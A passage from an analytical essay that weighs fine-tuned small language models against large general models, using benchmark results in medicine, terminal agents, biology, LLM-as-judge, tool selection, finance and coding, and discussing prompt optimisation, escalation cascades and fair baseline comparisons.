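Medical tuning helped in this test. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, had a win rate of 0.378 at 4 billion parameters, against 0.321 for the original. But Qwen3 4B, a general model of the same size that reasons before it answers, reached about 0.48, so choosing a better base model helped more than medical training. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, beat the older Qwen model it was tuned from. On benchmarks with checkable answers, it scored slightly below Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of about the same size, but on open-ended questions it led by 0.476 to 0.413. A tuned model keeps the base it was built on, and in medicine a year has been long enough for general models to catch up on at least part of the work.

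Doctors usually use these models through products, and the evidence on those products conflicts. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports an evaluation in which three general models outperformed two specialised clinical tools on medical knowledge, agreement with clinicians and real questions from clinicians. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) also describes general models outperforming specialised tools, including OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

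In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), however, US physicians who did not know which system had written each answer preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They rated it more accurate, more useful and better sourced. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, whereas an earlier evaluation that favoured general models used questions from an organisation's ChatGPT. People tend to ask a tool the kinds of questions they have found it answers well, so each set probably favours the system it came from. OpenEvidence's advantage also doesn't show that tuning a small model works, because the evaluators credit engineering and customisation in general.

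*LiveClin* (2026) provides some evidence that newer releases of general models don't by themselves bring better clinical reasoning, and it recommends optimising models for medicine specifically. On its clinical cases, o3 and GPT-5 were the best models, scoring slightly above attending physicians and below chief physicians. Both models date from 2025, so the finding may not hold for the models of late 2026.

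### Medical training that didn't help

Tuning a model on medical text can leave it worse at a medical task. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Meta's general Llama 3.1 with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had tuned on medical data. Both have 8 billion parameters. One task was to choose, from five options, the right definition of a term in a patient's record. The general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The other task was to say whether a word in a record was jargon, meaning a term that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

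The second difference is too large to be due to chance. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 examples that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it had labeled an ordinary word as jargon. It was also more confident in these errors. In almost all of its errors, the general model missed everyday words that have a special clinical meaning, such as "tears" in a note about a muscle. UltraMedical seems to have learned that words in medical records are usually technical.

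Keng and Sun also measured how much each internal component of the models contributed to the answer. Mostly the same components carried the knowledge of jargon in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to a few that pushed it towards answering "jargon". When they adjusted those weights using the benchmark's training examples, the gap with the general model closed.

This result shows the risk of choosing a model because its label matches one's field. UltraMedical's developers had tuned it for medicine in general rather than for spotting jargon, and a modest amount of training on that task fixed the problem. The result doesn't show that larger models do better, since both models are small.

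In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) found much the same with models that read images as well as text. They tested 18 models on 12 public datasets of X-rays, eye scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. The task was diagnosis in some datasets and answering questions about an image in others. Wherever they could, they paired a general model with a medical one of the same family and similar size, such as the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma.

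A simple average could mislead here, because the same datasets and models recur throughout and some datasets are harder than others. They used a linear mixed-effects model, which in outline is

score = α + β × G + (dataset effect) + (family effect) + (model effect) + error

where G is 1 for a general model and 0 for a medical one. The three effects in brackets absorb how hard a dataset is and how good a family or an individual model is overall. What remains in β is the average advantage of general models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For diagnosis the score is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. For questions it is accuracy. The brackets in this table hold 95% confidence intervals:

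| Comparison | β, diagnosis | β, questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Both as downloaded | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.03) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| General model tuned on the task, medical model as downloaded | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.14) |
| Both tuned, on image types that the medical models had hardly seen | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.11) |

Before any tuning on the task, medical models had a small advantage over general ones, which was clear only for questions about images. With light tuning, a general model outperformed them. For diagnosis, Zhong and colleagues left the model frozen and trained only a simple classifier on its output. On a set of chest X-rays, this raised the general models' average AUROC from 50.4%, about chance, to 84.5%.

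In the middle row, only the general model had seen labelled examples of the task, so the comparison is uneven. It shows the value of those labels, and the general models that benefited had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The study therefore also supports the case for small fine-tuned models, since a small model tuned for one task did better than a model trained for the whole field. However, OpenAI's large model o3 still outperformed the small tuned models on MedXpertQA-MM, the hardest set of questions about images.

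### Long tasks at the command line

The gap between small and large models is much wider when the model has to work for a long time on its own. In a terminal task, an agent runs commands on a computer to repair a program, set up a server or process data, and uses the output to decide what to do next. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 such tasks, the best systems succeed 87.4% of the time and the strongest small model 28.8%.

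To find out what lies behind the gap, they compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two small ones. Qwen3.5-9B is a general model with 9 billion parameters, and Tmax-9B is the same model after further training for terminal work. All three used the same harness (changing it can also change the scores). Each model attempted every task 32 times, on Terminal-Bench and on an easier set of 100 tasks called TBLite:

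| | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite, one attempt | 42.0% | 55.1% | 72.8% |
| TBLite, at least one success in 32 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, one attempt | 21.6% | 31.5% | 62.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, at least one success in 32 | 56.2% | 61.8% | not stated |

The small models solve most of the TBLite tasks when given enough attempts, so they often fail because they are unreliable, not because they can't do the task. But someone then has to identify which attempt succeeded. Each task in the experiment came with a program that checked the result, and real jobs often don't have one.

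Suvarna and colleagues asked each model to pick the best of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts per task. On TBLite, picking at random would succeed 42.0% of the time, and always picking a successful attempt when there was one would succeed 85.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's picks succeeded 54.2% of the time, Tmax-9B's 55.4% and GLM-5.2's 64.6%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was.

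Tuning for terminal work added 13 points to the small model's success on a single attempt but only about one point to its ability to recognise a good attempt, though it did make the model's forecasts more realistic. Before starting a TBLite task, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of success by 38 percentage points on average, Tmax-9B by 22 and GLM-5.2 by 13. Overestimation is a problem for a firm that hopes to use a small model first and pass the hard cases to a large one, because a small model that predicts success on nearly every task will pass on few of them.

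A firm that can check results automatically has more reason to use a small model for such work. Tmax-9B solved more TBLite tasks with 32 attempts than GLM-5.2 did with one. On the harder Terminal-Bench tasks, Tmax-9B with 32 attempts only matched GLM-5.2 with one.

### Why more training can hurt

Andreakis and colleagues' compass-direction models scored 100% on familiar templates but failed on some that were left out of training. A study of biology models shows how such a gap develops. Training favors any pattern that reduces errors on the training examples, whether or not it holds elsewhere. Early on, the model mostly learns what the task is and what kind of evidence counts, which helps with all cases. Later, more of the improvement comes from peculiarities of the training set, and relying on them makes the model worse on cases that lack them.

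Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained more than 100 models, mostly Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, connected to other models that read DNA, RNA or protein data. They tested each task on in-distribution cases, which resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution cases, which differ from it in a way that matters to a biologist. In the DNA task, the model works out how a genetic variant leads to disease through a chain of interacting molecules, and the out-of-distribution cases involve molecular networks absent from the training data. In the RNA task, the model picks the best drug target among five genes. Training covered four diseases, and the out-of-distribution test used a fifth, the liver cancer hepatoblastoma.

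On the DNA task, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on in-distribution cases rose from about 0.68 after one pass through the training data to about 0.90 after 16. Its accuracy on the unseen networks peaked at about 0.73 after two to four passes and fell to about 0.68 after 32. On the RNA task, out-of-distribution accuracy fell about 18 percentage points from its peak. The 4-billion-parameter model behaved the same way. Using a different base model, Gemma 4 E2B (the model Airbnb tuned), raised the scores but did not remove the trade-off.

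A firm could easily miss this, because the usual way to decide when to stop training is to watch the score on labelled data held back at random, which resembles the training data. On the DNA task, that method would have led to about 16 passes, by which time accuracy on new networks was already falling. To see the decline, the firm needs test cases from somewhere else, such as a later year or a branch whose letters it left out of training.

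Training on more examples can soften the trade-off, and it worked better than making more passes over the same ones. With a single pass on the protein task, going from 4,000 to 20,000 examples raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.17 to 0.23 on familiar species and from 0.11 to 0.22 on new ones. Reinforcement learning after brief supervised training also helped, perhaps because it rewards a correct answer without requiring the model to copy particular reasoning. When Fesser and colleagues fixed the total at eight passes on the DNA task, one to three supervised passes followed by reinforcement learning gave about 0.78 on unseen networks, while eight supervised passes gave about 0.71 with Qwen3 and 0.68 with Gemma.

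They scored only final answers, so they can't tell whether the better models reasoned about biology or used shortcuts that happened to carry over. Their results show that supervised tuning can have drawbacks, but they didn't test a large general model, so we don't know whether one would have done better on the unseen networks.

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) do make that comparison in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, and the researchers tuned models for this job in English, Spanish and Basque. Each judge reads an answer and a marking guide and gives a score from 1 to 5. The researchers tested the judges on RECON, which was built in the same way as the training data, and on FLASK, where people assigned the scores. The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and the reference scores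 in English, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Latxa is a family of models adapted from Llama for Basque.

| Judge | RECON (like the training data) | FLASK (different data) |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, prompt only | 0.526 | 0.301 |
| Latxa 8B, tuned | 0.841 | 0.393 |
| Latxa 70B, prompt only | 0.803 | 0.594 |
| Latxa 70B, tuned | 0.900 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt only | 0.844 | 0.684 |

On RECON, the tuned 8-billion-parameter judge was as good as GPT-5.2. In Basque, which large models have seen little of, the best tuned judge of that size scored clearly higher than GPT-5.2, 0.805 to 0.700. On FLASK, the tuned judge was far behind GPT-5.2 in all three languages. A firm that tested only on data like its own would have concluded the two models were equal.

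In the middle rows, tuning improved the smaller Latxa model on both tests but made the larger, 70-billion-parameter one worse on FLASK. With each pass through the training data, the larger model gave more answers the top score of 5. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the knowledge to judge answers without training, so it could only gain, while the larger one could already judge fairly well and lost some of that ability. Some of the drop in correlation from RECON to FLASK may come from the labels. A language model generated RECON's answers to match target scores, while FLASK's scores reflect the opinions of human readers, which are probably harder to predict. But that would also affect GPT-5.2, whose correlation fell much less.

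### Choosing tools that weren't in the training data

Those who favour small models reply that some skills do carry over. The best evidence for this comes from *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (October 2026), in which Zhou, Magesh and colleagues trained small models to choose software tools for an agent, then tested them on collections of tools the models had never seen. Jhandi and colleagues had tested their model only on the collection that supplied its training data.

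An agent may have more than ten thousand tools available, too many to describe in one prompt. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to split a user's request into steps, such as booking a flight and finding a hotel. An ordinary keyword search returns up to 15 tools for each step, and the model reads their descriptions and picks one. The training used about 21,000 requests from ToolBench, first with worked examples from a larger model and then with reinforcement learning.

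The reward for splitting a request depends on how well the search engine does with the resulting steps. Suppose a request needs N tools and the model writes n steps, of which m lead the search engine to a needed tool, the j-th of them at position ρⱼ in its results. Then

precision = m / n

recall = (1 / N) × (1/ρ₁ + … + 1/ρₘ)

and the reward is their harmonic mean, F1. If a request needs two tools, and the model writes three steps, two of which find a needed tool at positions 1 and 2, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.75 and the reward is about 0.71. The model does well by describing each step clearly and leaving out unnecessary ones, and neither requires it to know any particular tool.

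A request counts as a success only if the model chooses exactly the right set of tools. The comparison is with Llama-4-Maverick, a general model with 402 billion parameters, which the researchers prompted in several ways. The table shows success rates in percent, using whichever prompting method worked best for Maverick on each test:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-4-Maverick, prompted |
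|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 (source of training data) | 20.5 | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| ToolBench G2 (about 9% of its tools shared with G3) | 11.2 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Gorilla | 8.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| CRAFT | 53.4 | 69.0 | 47.9 |
| TaskBench | 55.3 | 72.8 | 80.6 |

Training on one collection improved the small model by 15 to 22 points on each of the other four, so it learned something more general than the ToolBench catalogue. Replacing the keyword search with a better search engine also raised the models' success without retraining.

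This differs from the biology results because a new tool comes with a description in the prompt, which gives the model the knowledge it needs to choose. A disease or molecular network that the model hasn't encountered may work by a different mechanism, which the prompt doesn't explain. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' search agents carried over to new question sets because they looked up the facts.

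The transfer has limits. Success fell from 41.5% to 25.8% on ToolBench G2, even though it comes from the same marketplace of online services as the training data. Each request in Gorilla and CRAFT needs only one tool, so the model doesn't have to split the request. Only TaskBench combines unfamiliar subjects with requests that need several tools, and Maverick won there by eight points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to the splitting step, which they think takes some knowledge of the subject, and advocates of large models have made a similar argument.

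Maverick is also a weak baseline. Meta released it in April 2025, and the researchers didn't test any of the large reasoning models of 2026. On ToolBench G3, they also used the same rules to remove tools that a request didn't clearly call for from both the training and test answers. The small models could learn from thousands of examples which tools to leave out, while Maverick had only a prompt with a few. This doesn't explain the gains on the other collections as easily. But a current model with a clearer prompt, which nobody has yet tested, might well close the 11-point gap on ToolBench G3.

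## Middle positions that tune larger models or divide the work

Firms have options between a small fine-tuned model and a large general-purpose one. Some practitioners tune a large model on their own data. Others leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the prompt until a cheaper model can follow it, or try the cheap model first and use a large one only when the cheap one does poorly.

### Tuning a large model

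Bridgewater's researchers tuned Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, for six document-filtering tasks that the firm's investors do every day. In three of them, the model judges whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, or whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. In the other three, it finds boilerplate, the text that a research report or an email repeats from one issue to the next. Accuracy is how often a model agreed with the investors. For example, the investors considered an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant and one about US shares falling after he threatened new tariffs on China relevant.

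The team tried prompting first. Given a bare description of each task, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy. The investors then wrote proper instructions and reframed some of the tasks. For example, a small company's stock market listing is financial news, but it's too minor to interest an investor who follows whole economies, so the new prompt added a separate label for relevant but uninteresting articles. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt optimisation didn't improve it further. The best of these models reached 78.2%, just under the 80% investors expect from a system they could trust.

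The team tuned on the labels it had bought, after the investors had rechecked those that differed from a first model's predictions. This saves expert time but misses mistakes that the original labellers made consistently, because the first model learns to repeat them.

The training method was reinforcement fine-tuning, and the standard version wasn't enough:

| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
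|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, untuned | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard reinforcement fine-tuning | 73.5% |
| Best general model, prompted | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, final recipe | 84.7% |

In the final recipe, each batch of training examples came from a single task, and the tasks took turns. The team also switched to a different formula for turning rewards into weight changes. Finally, they penalised the model for drifting away from a teacher, which was an earlier version of the same model. The score for each attempt became

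r = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

where the average runs over the tokens in the attempt, the two probabilities are those that the current model and the teacher give each token, and β sets how heavily drifting counts. Every 20 steps the training program made the current model the new teacher, but only if its accuracy on validation examples had reached a new high.

Leaving out any one of these changes cut accuracy to between 72% and 75%, below the best prompted model. A firm that tuned the same model on the same labels in the ordinary way would have concluded that prompting was better.

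The finished model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best prompted one and cost 13.8 times less per task to run, not counting the investors' time or the training. Bridgewater attributes the saving to the model's smaller size, but it is smaller only than the proprietary models and is still more than 20 times the size limit for a small model. The result supports specialising a model but not choosing a small one, because separating the effect of size from that of tuning would take a small model tuned on the same labels.

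The study dates from June 2026, before the strongest current models came out. Its researchers expected little from newer releases because GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate, but that compares just two similar models. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the results come from the companies' own evaluation and that both have a commercial interest. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service the team used to train the model.

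SWE-2, a coding model released in September 2026, started from a much larger base. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), it is Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, after further reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin and sells SWE-2 through it. The table compares SWE-2 with its base, with Cognition's previous model (SWE-1.7) and with two proprietary models:

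| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

Cognition says that tuning added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks, and on these four the gain was 4.5 to 5.8 points. That is respectable, since Kimi K3's developers had already trained it extensively for the same kind of work. But the choice of base model mattered more. Even before Cognition tuned it, Kimi K3 beat SWE-1.7 on all four tests, by 31 points on DeepSWE. SWE-1.7 was built on a model with roughly a third as many parameters. Even after tuning, SWE-2 scored less than half as high as GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.

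The training also aimed to make the model cheaper to use. For each attempt at a task, the reward was

R = S − λₑC

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λₑ is a penalty that depends on the reasoning effort e. If λₑ were 0.05 per dollar, a success that cost $4 would earn 0.80 and a success that cost $1 would earn 0.95. The model therefore learns to spend more only when spending more makes success likelier. Cognition set a different penalty for each effort level and trained all the levels in one run.

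At medium effort, SWE-2 took an average of 53 steps per task on FrontierCode, compared with 127 for SWE-1.7. It scored higher and cost 81% less, even though its base is almost three times as large. A larger model can evidently cost less per task if it wastes less work. SWE-1.7's users had complained that it explored too much on simple jobs. Cognition also reports that SWE-2 scored within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode at 64% less cost. But FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark.

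Cognition's reward depends on checking whether an attempt succeeded, but much office work can't be checked automatically. Paper Instruments, a company that trains models for such work, instead used a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task. Writing good criteria is the hard part. A criterion that copies the wording of a reference answer rejects other good answers, and one that asks for "a useful forecast update" accepts nearly anything, so each criterion has to state the fact or condition that earns credit.

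Paper Instruments generated tasks of this kind in finance, law, consulting and operations and used them to train an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash (*Ultramarine 1 Flash*, 2026). The model's scores rose by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks, and it generated 6.5% fewer tokens. On the company's own set of tasks, the trained model cost $0.13 per task. It outscored Claude Fable 5, which cost $8.19, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $2.09, and came within three points of GPT-6 Sol, which cost $1.26.

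Tuning saved only 6.5% of tokens, so it can't be the main reason for that price difference. Most of the difference must come from GLM-5.3 Flash already being cheap before tuning. The proprietary models also ran at their highest reasoning effort, which can multiply the cost of a task for little or no gain.

### Fitting the prompt to a cheaper model

A firm that wants to avoid the labeling and time that tuning takes can revise its prompts instead, since a prompt written for one model may not suit another. Not Diamond's *Better Models, Worse Results* (2025) describes customers who moved to a newer model, kept their old prompts and got worse results. If this is common, a test that gives every model the same prompt, as He and colleagues' test of clarifying questions did, partly measures how well that prompt suits each model.

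*Weaker models, stronger results* is by Not Diamond, which sells prompt optimisation. It compares two models on CLINC150, a public dataset for recognising what chatbot users want. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.75%. Flash scored 97.5% after prompt optimisation, but Pro might also have improved with an optimised prompt.

Rewriting helps less when a model has to hold a long conversation and act on it. *Tau² Benchmark* (Hejman, 2025) used a test that simulates customer service in fields such as telecoms, where the agent must follow a written policy. Rewriting the policy raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 55% to 67.5%, which closed less than a third of the gap to the full GPT-5's score of about 97%.

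Worked examples in the prompt seem to help small models more than methods designed to replace them. *Meta-Tool* used a second neural network, with 228 million parameters, to generate extra weights meant to adapt a small model to a new tool without fine-tuning, but these weights brought no measurable improvement. Examples in the prompt contributed 21.5% to performance, and documentation contributed 5%. With well-designed prompts, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 79.7% of GPT-5's average performance and responded about ten times faster.

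A small model can also learn to write prompts for a larger one. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), at Google Research, train a small model to do this with reinforcement learning, while the larger model's weights stay frozen. The small model's reward depends on how well the larger one does the task, and the training also draws on written critiques of earlier attempts. Once trained, the small model writes a good prompt in one pass, instead of a person or program revising it repeatedly. The firm still pays for every answer from the larger model, so this improves effectiveness more than it cuts cost.

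How much changing the prompt helps depends on the task. At Bridgewater, better instructions improved results but did not match the company's tuned model, whereas at Airbnb, a longer prompt let the large models match the company's own.

A firm can sometimes cut its bill by changing the harness while keeping the same model. Pinecone's *The ceiling was never the model* reports a test on 97 banking tasks from τ-Knowledge, a benchmark in which the agent has to find the right policy before it acts. Pinecone gave the agents Nexus, a product it sells, as a knowledge source to query. With GPT-5.2, model calls per task fell from 82 to 43, and Pinecone reports 12% higher accuracy at 80% lower cost. With GPT-5.5, accuracy held and cost fell by 77%. Pinecone's dollar example shows a smaller cut of 63%, from $1.45 to $0.53 for a task.

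On another banking benchmark, Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, found that different models failed in different ways when given the same prompt, and adapted the instructions to each model. In one configuration, the system also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar reported results for three budget settings and measured success on held-out tasks, which guards against instructions that fit only the cases their writer had seen.

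The 7% in the title is the total cost of running the models as a share of the cost of running a frontier model, one of the strongest on the market. It excludes the developer's time, which adds more to the cost per case at a firm with little traffic. The method also requires knowing which runs succeeded. A benchmark provides that information, but a bank may learn of a failure only when a customer complains.

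### Passing hard cases to a larger model

In an escalation system, also called a cascade, the cheap model answers first. The harness then looks at some signal of whether the answer is reliable and sends doubtful cases to a larger model. A router, by contrast, picks a model before any of them has answered. It never pays for a failed first attempt, but it has less to go on. If the cheap model costs s per case, the check costs k, and the harness escalates a share p of cases to a large model that costs L, the average cost per case under escalation is

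s + k + pL

Since L is much bigger than s, the cost depends mostly on p, and accuracy depends largely on whether the escalated cases include the small model's errors. Suppose a small model labels 1,000 letters, gets 900 right, and escalates 200, and the large model gets 90% right of whatever it receives. With a good signal, the 200 might include 80 of the 100 errors. The large model then gets 20 letters wrong, the 20 errors that weren't escalated remain, and accuracy rises to 96%. At 6.4 cents a letter for GPT-6 Astra, the large model costs $12.80, compared with $64 if it received every letter.

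If the signal is useless, the 200 letters are a random sample and contain only 20 of the errors. The large model also gets 20 of the 200 wrong, so the firm spends $12.80 and accuracy stays at 90%.

A tuned classifier's output probabilities can help identify which cases to send to a large model, with almost no extra computation. Airbnb's score for blocking content comes from the probabilities that Gibson and Elmalaha's model gives to its output tokens, and a firm could send every case with a middling score to a large model. This works only if the classifier has low confidence when it is wrong. UltraMedical, the medical model that labelled ordinary words as jargon, was more confident in those errors, so this method would have missed many of them.

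The harness can also use agreement as a signal, asking the cheap model the same question several times and escalating if the answers differ. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues combine this check with worked examples in the prompt. They offer the combination to teams that can't wait for fine-tuning, which they say takes days and commits a team to a fixed design. But repeated answers multiply the cheap model's cost, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass the check.

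Asking the model whether it will succeed is a poor substitute, because the small models in Suvarna and colleagues' terminal tests greatly overestimated their chances.

The safest signal is a test of the finished work. Hurley (2026), in *How to test agent cost-efficiency with Braintrust*, compared several policies on customer support tickets, using the same quality checks for all of them:

| Policy | Tickets resolved | Cost per resolved ticket |
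|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 68–70% | not stated |
| Frontier model only | about 85% | about $0.0190 |
| Escalation | about 93% | $0.0125–$0.0146 |

Escalation resolved more tickets than using the better model every time, probably because it gives a ticket another attempt after a failed check. Part of the gain would then come from checking and retrying rather than from the mix of models. At 10,000 tickets a month, one of the escalation policies costs about $135 and the frontier model about $161. For most firms, the extra 800 resolved tickets would matter far more than the $26 it saves. Braintrust, which published the comparison, sells tools for running such checks.

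Routers have to estimate difficulty from the request alone, and the estimate can be poor. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* used 300 prompts, including ordinary chat, mathematics and programming, and a separate set of 100 to adjust the routers. A rule-based score of a prompt's apparent complexity did not predict whether the cheap model would give an acceptable answer. A router that uses the prompt's meaning did significantly better than a control with shuffled choices, but the rule-based router did not. This finding is more believable because LiteLLM makes routing software and had little reason to publicise the failure.

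An escalation system may also rank its models in the wrong order. In the same benchmark, the middle model cost 14.1 times as much as the cheap one and gave worse results, so sending a prompt up to it tended to raise the cost and lower the quality. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Microsoft Research router for agents that call tools, found that larger models don't consistently perform better and that a model with a low price per token can cost more overall because it reasons at length. Before building an escalation system, a firm therefore has to test each model on the firm's own cases and count the tokens it uses.

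The best choice of model also depends on the prompt, since a cheap model with a long prompt may beat a better one with a short prompt. *TREACLE* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that selects the model and prompt together for each question, within a limit on total spending and response time.

In agents, a router can choose a model by the type of step. A coding agent spends most of its turns reading files, searching and running tests, and only a few on editing code, which takes the hard reasoning. *Route by what subtask the agent is doing* (Khalil) describes an experimental LiteLLM router that picks a model for each phase. On a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it matched the quality of using Claude Opus 5 throughout and cost 46% less. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) also assigns models by type of step, using three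 tiers of model, one of which runs on a desktop computer.

Switching models mid-job adds a cost, because one model can't use a provider's cache for another. A large model that takes over after 100,000 tokens of history has to read all of them at full price. For GPT-6 Astra that costs $1.00, against $0.10 if it had handled the job from the start and the history were in its cache. Escalating early, or passing on only a summary of the history, avoids much of this cost, though a summary may leave out the detail that made the case hard.

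## Why changing only the backbone can misstate the value of fine-tuning

The quickest way for a firm to test whether tuning a small model was worthwhile is to replace it with a large one and run the same cases again, with the same prompt, tools and output limits. Although this backbone-only comparison replaces just one part of the system, it changes both the model and the tuning, because the small model was trained on the task and the large one wasn't. It also leaves the rest of the system at settings the firm chose for the small model.

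The score of a system depends on at least four things, so write it as S(m, t, h, b). Here m is the model, t is 1 if the firm has tuned it and 0 if not, h is the harness, including the prompt, and b is the token budget, the number of tokens the model may generate per case. The gain from tuning a small model is

S(small, 1, h, b) − S(small, 0, h, b)

where only t changes. A backbone-only comparison measures something else:

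S(small, 1, hₛ, bₛ) − S(large, 0, hₛ, bₛ)

where hₛ and bₛ are the harness and budget that the firm settled on for the small model. This difference equals the gain from tuning minus the large model's lead over the untuned small model under the same conditions. If those conditions hold the large model back, its lead comes out too small and the tuning looks better than it is.

The scores in this table are invented, but they show how much the baseline can matter:

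| System (invented scores) | Tokens generated per case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untuned | 300 | 55 |
| Small model, tuned | 300 | 82 |
| Large model in the small model's harness | 300 | 74 |
| Large model in its own harness, with reasoning | 6,000 | 84 |
| Large model, tuned, in its own harness, with reasoning | 6,000 | 90 |

Tuning raised the small model's score by 27 points. When only the backbone changes, the tuned model leads the large model by 8 points, because the large model scored 19 points higher than the small one before tuning. With a suitable harness and reasoning enabled, the large model leads the tuned model by 2 points. The same tuning therefore looks worth +27, +8 or −2 points depending on the comparison, and sellers of fine-tuning and sellers of large models could each quote a correct number that favors their product.

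If the firm can tune the large model too, the small one falls 8 points behind. Tuning adds only 6 points to the large model because it could already do most of the task. Zubiaga and colleagues also found that tuning helped the larger of their judge models less on familiar data, raising the correlation by about 0.3 for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 0.1 for the 70-billion one.

A 2-point deficit in accuracy may still be worth accepting. Over 1,000 cases, the tuned small model makes 20 more errors than the large one but generates 5.7 million fewer tokens, a twentyfold reduction. The backbone-only comparison hides this saving because it holds both models to about 300 tokens per case. It also overstates how much tuning improved accuracy.

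### A cap on output

In relation extraction, a model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them from a fixed list, such as "educated at" for a person and a university. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tuned five small models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters for this task, using up to 200,000 examples each time. In April 2026 they compared the tuned models with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores are F1, averaged over seven collections of news, web and encyclopaedia text:

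| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 2 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, tuned | 2 | 0.828 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 0 | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.662 |

The fairest comparison with the large models uses the row for Llama without worked examples, since the large models got none either. There, Llama leads GPT-5.4 by 13 points. But the large models could generate at most 64 tokens per answer. Christou and Tsoumakas call this limit harmless because a label is only a few tokens long, but they also acknowledge that 64 tokens is far too few for a reasoning trace. The large models therefore in effect answered without reasoning. OpenAI suggests an allowance nearly 400 times as large for its reasoning models.

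The researchers left GPT-5.4's reasoning effort at its default, "none", so the cap didn't cut off any reasoning. The score of 0.693 is therefore fair for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, but the test doesn't show how it would do with reasoning switched on. Reasoning might not improve the score much. Airbnb's engineers found that more reasoning made no real difference on their classification task, and labeling conventions are hard to work out by thinking.

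The 64-token cap may have hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro more. The researchers dropped it from the comparison because fewer than 11% of its answers matched an allowed label, but it normally reasons before answering and may well have run out of tokens before reaching the label. Similarly, one of the tuned small models, SmolLM3-3B, scored zero on every benchmark after training on a mixture of general and literary text because it wrote out reasoning where the label should have been. It scored 0.18 with reasoning switched off, and a version trained and tested with two worked examples scored 0.78. The zero alone is therefore misleading about SmolLM3-3B, and Gemini's result doesn't support a conclusion about that model either.

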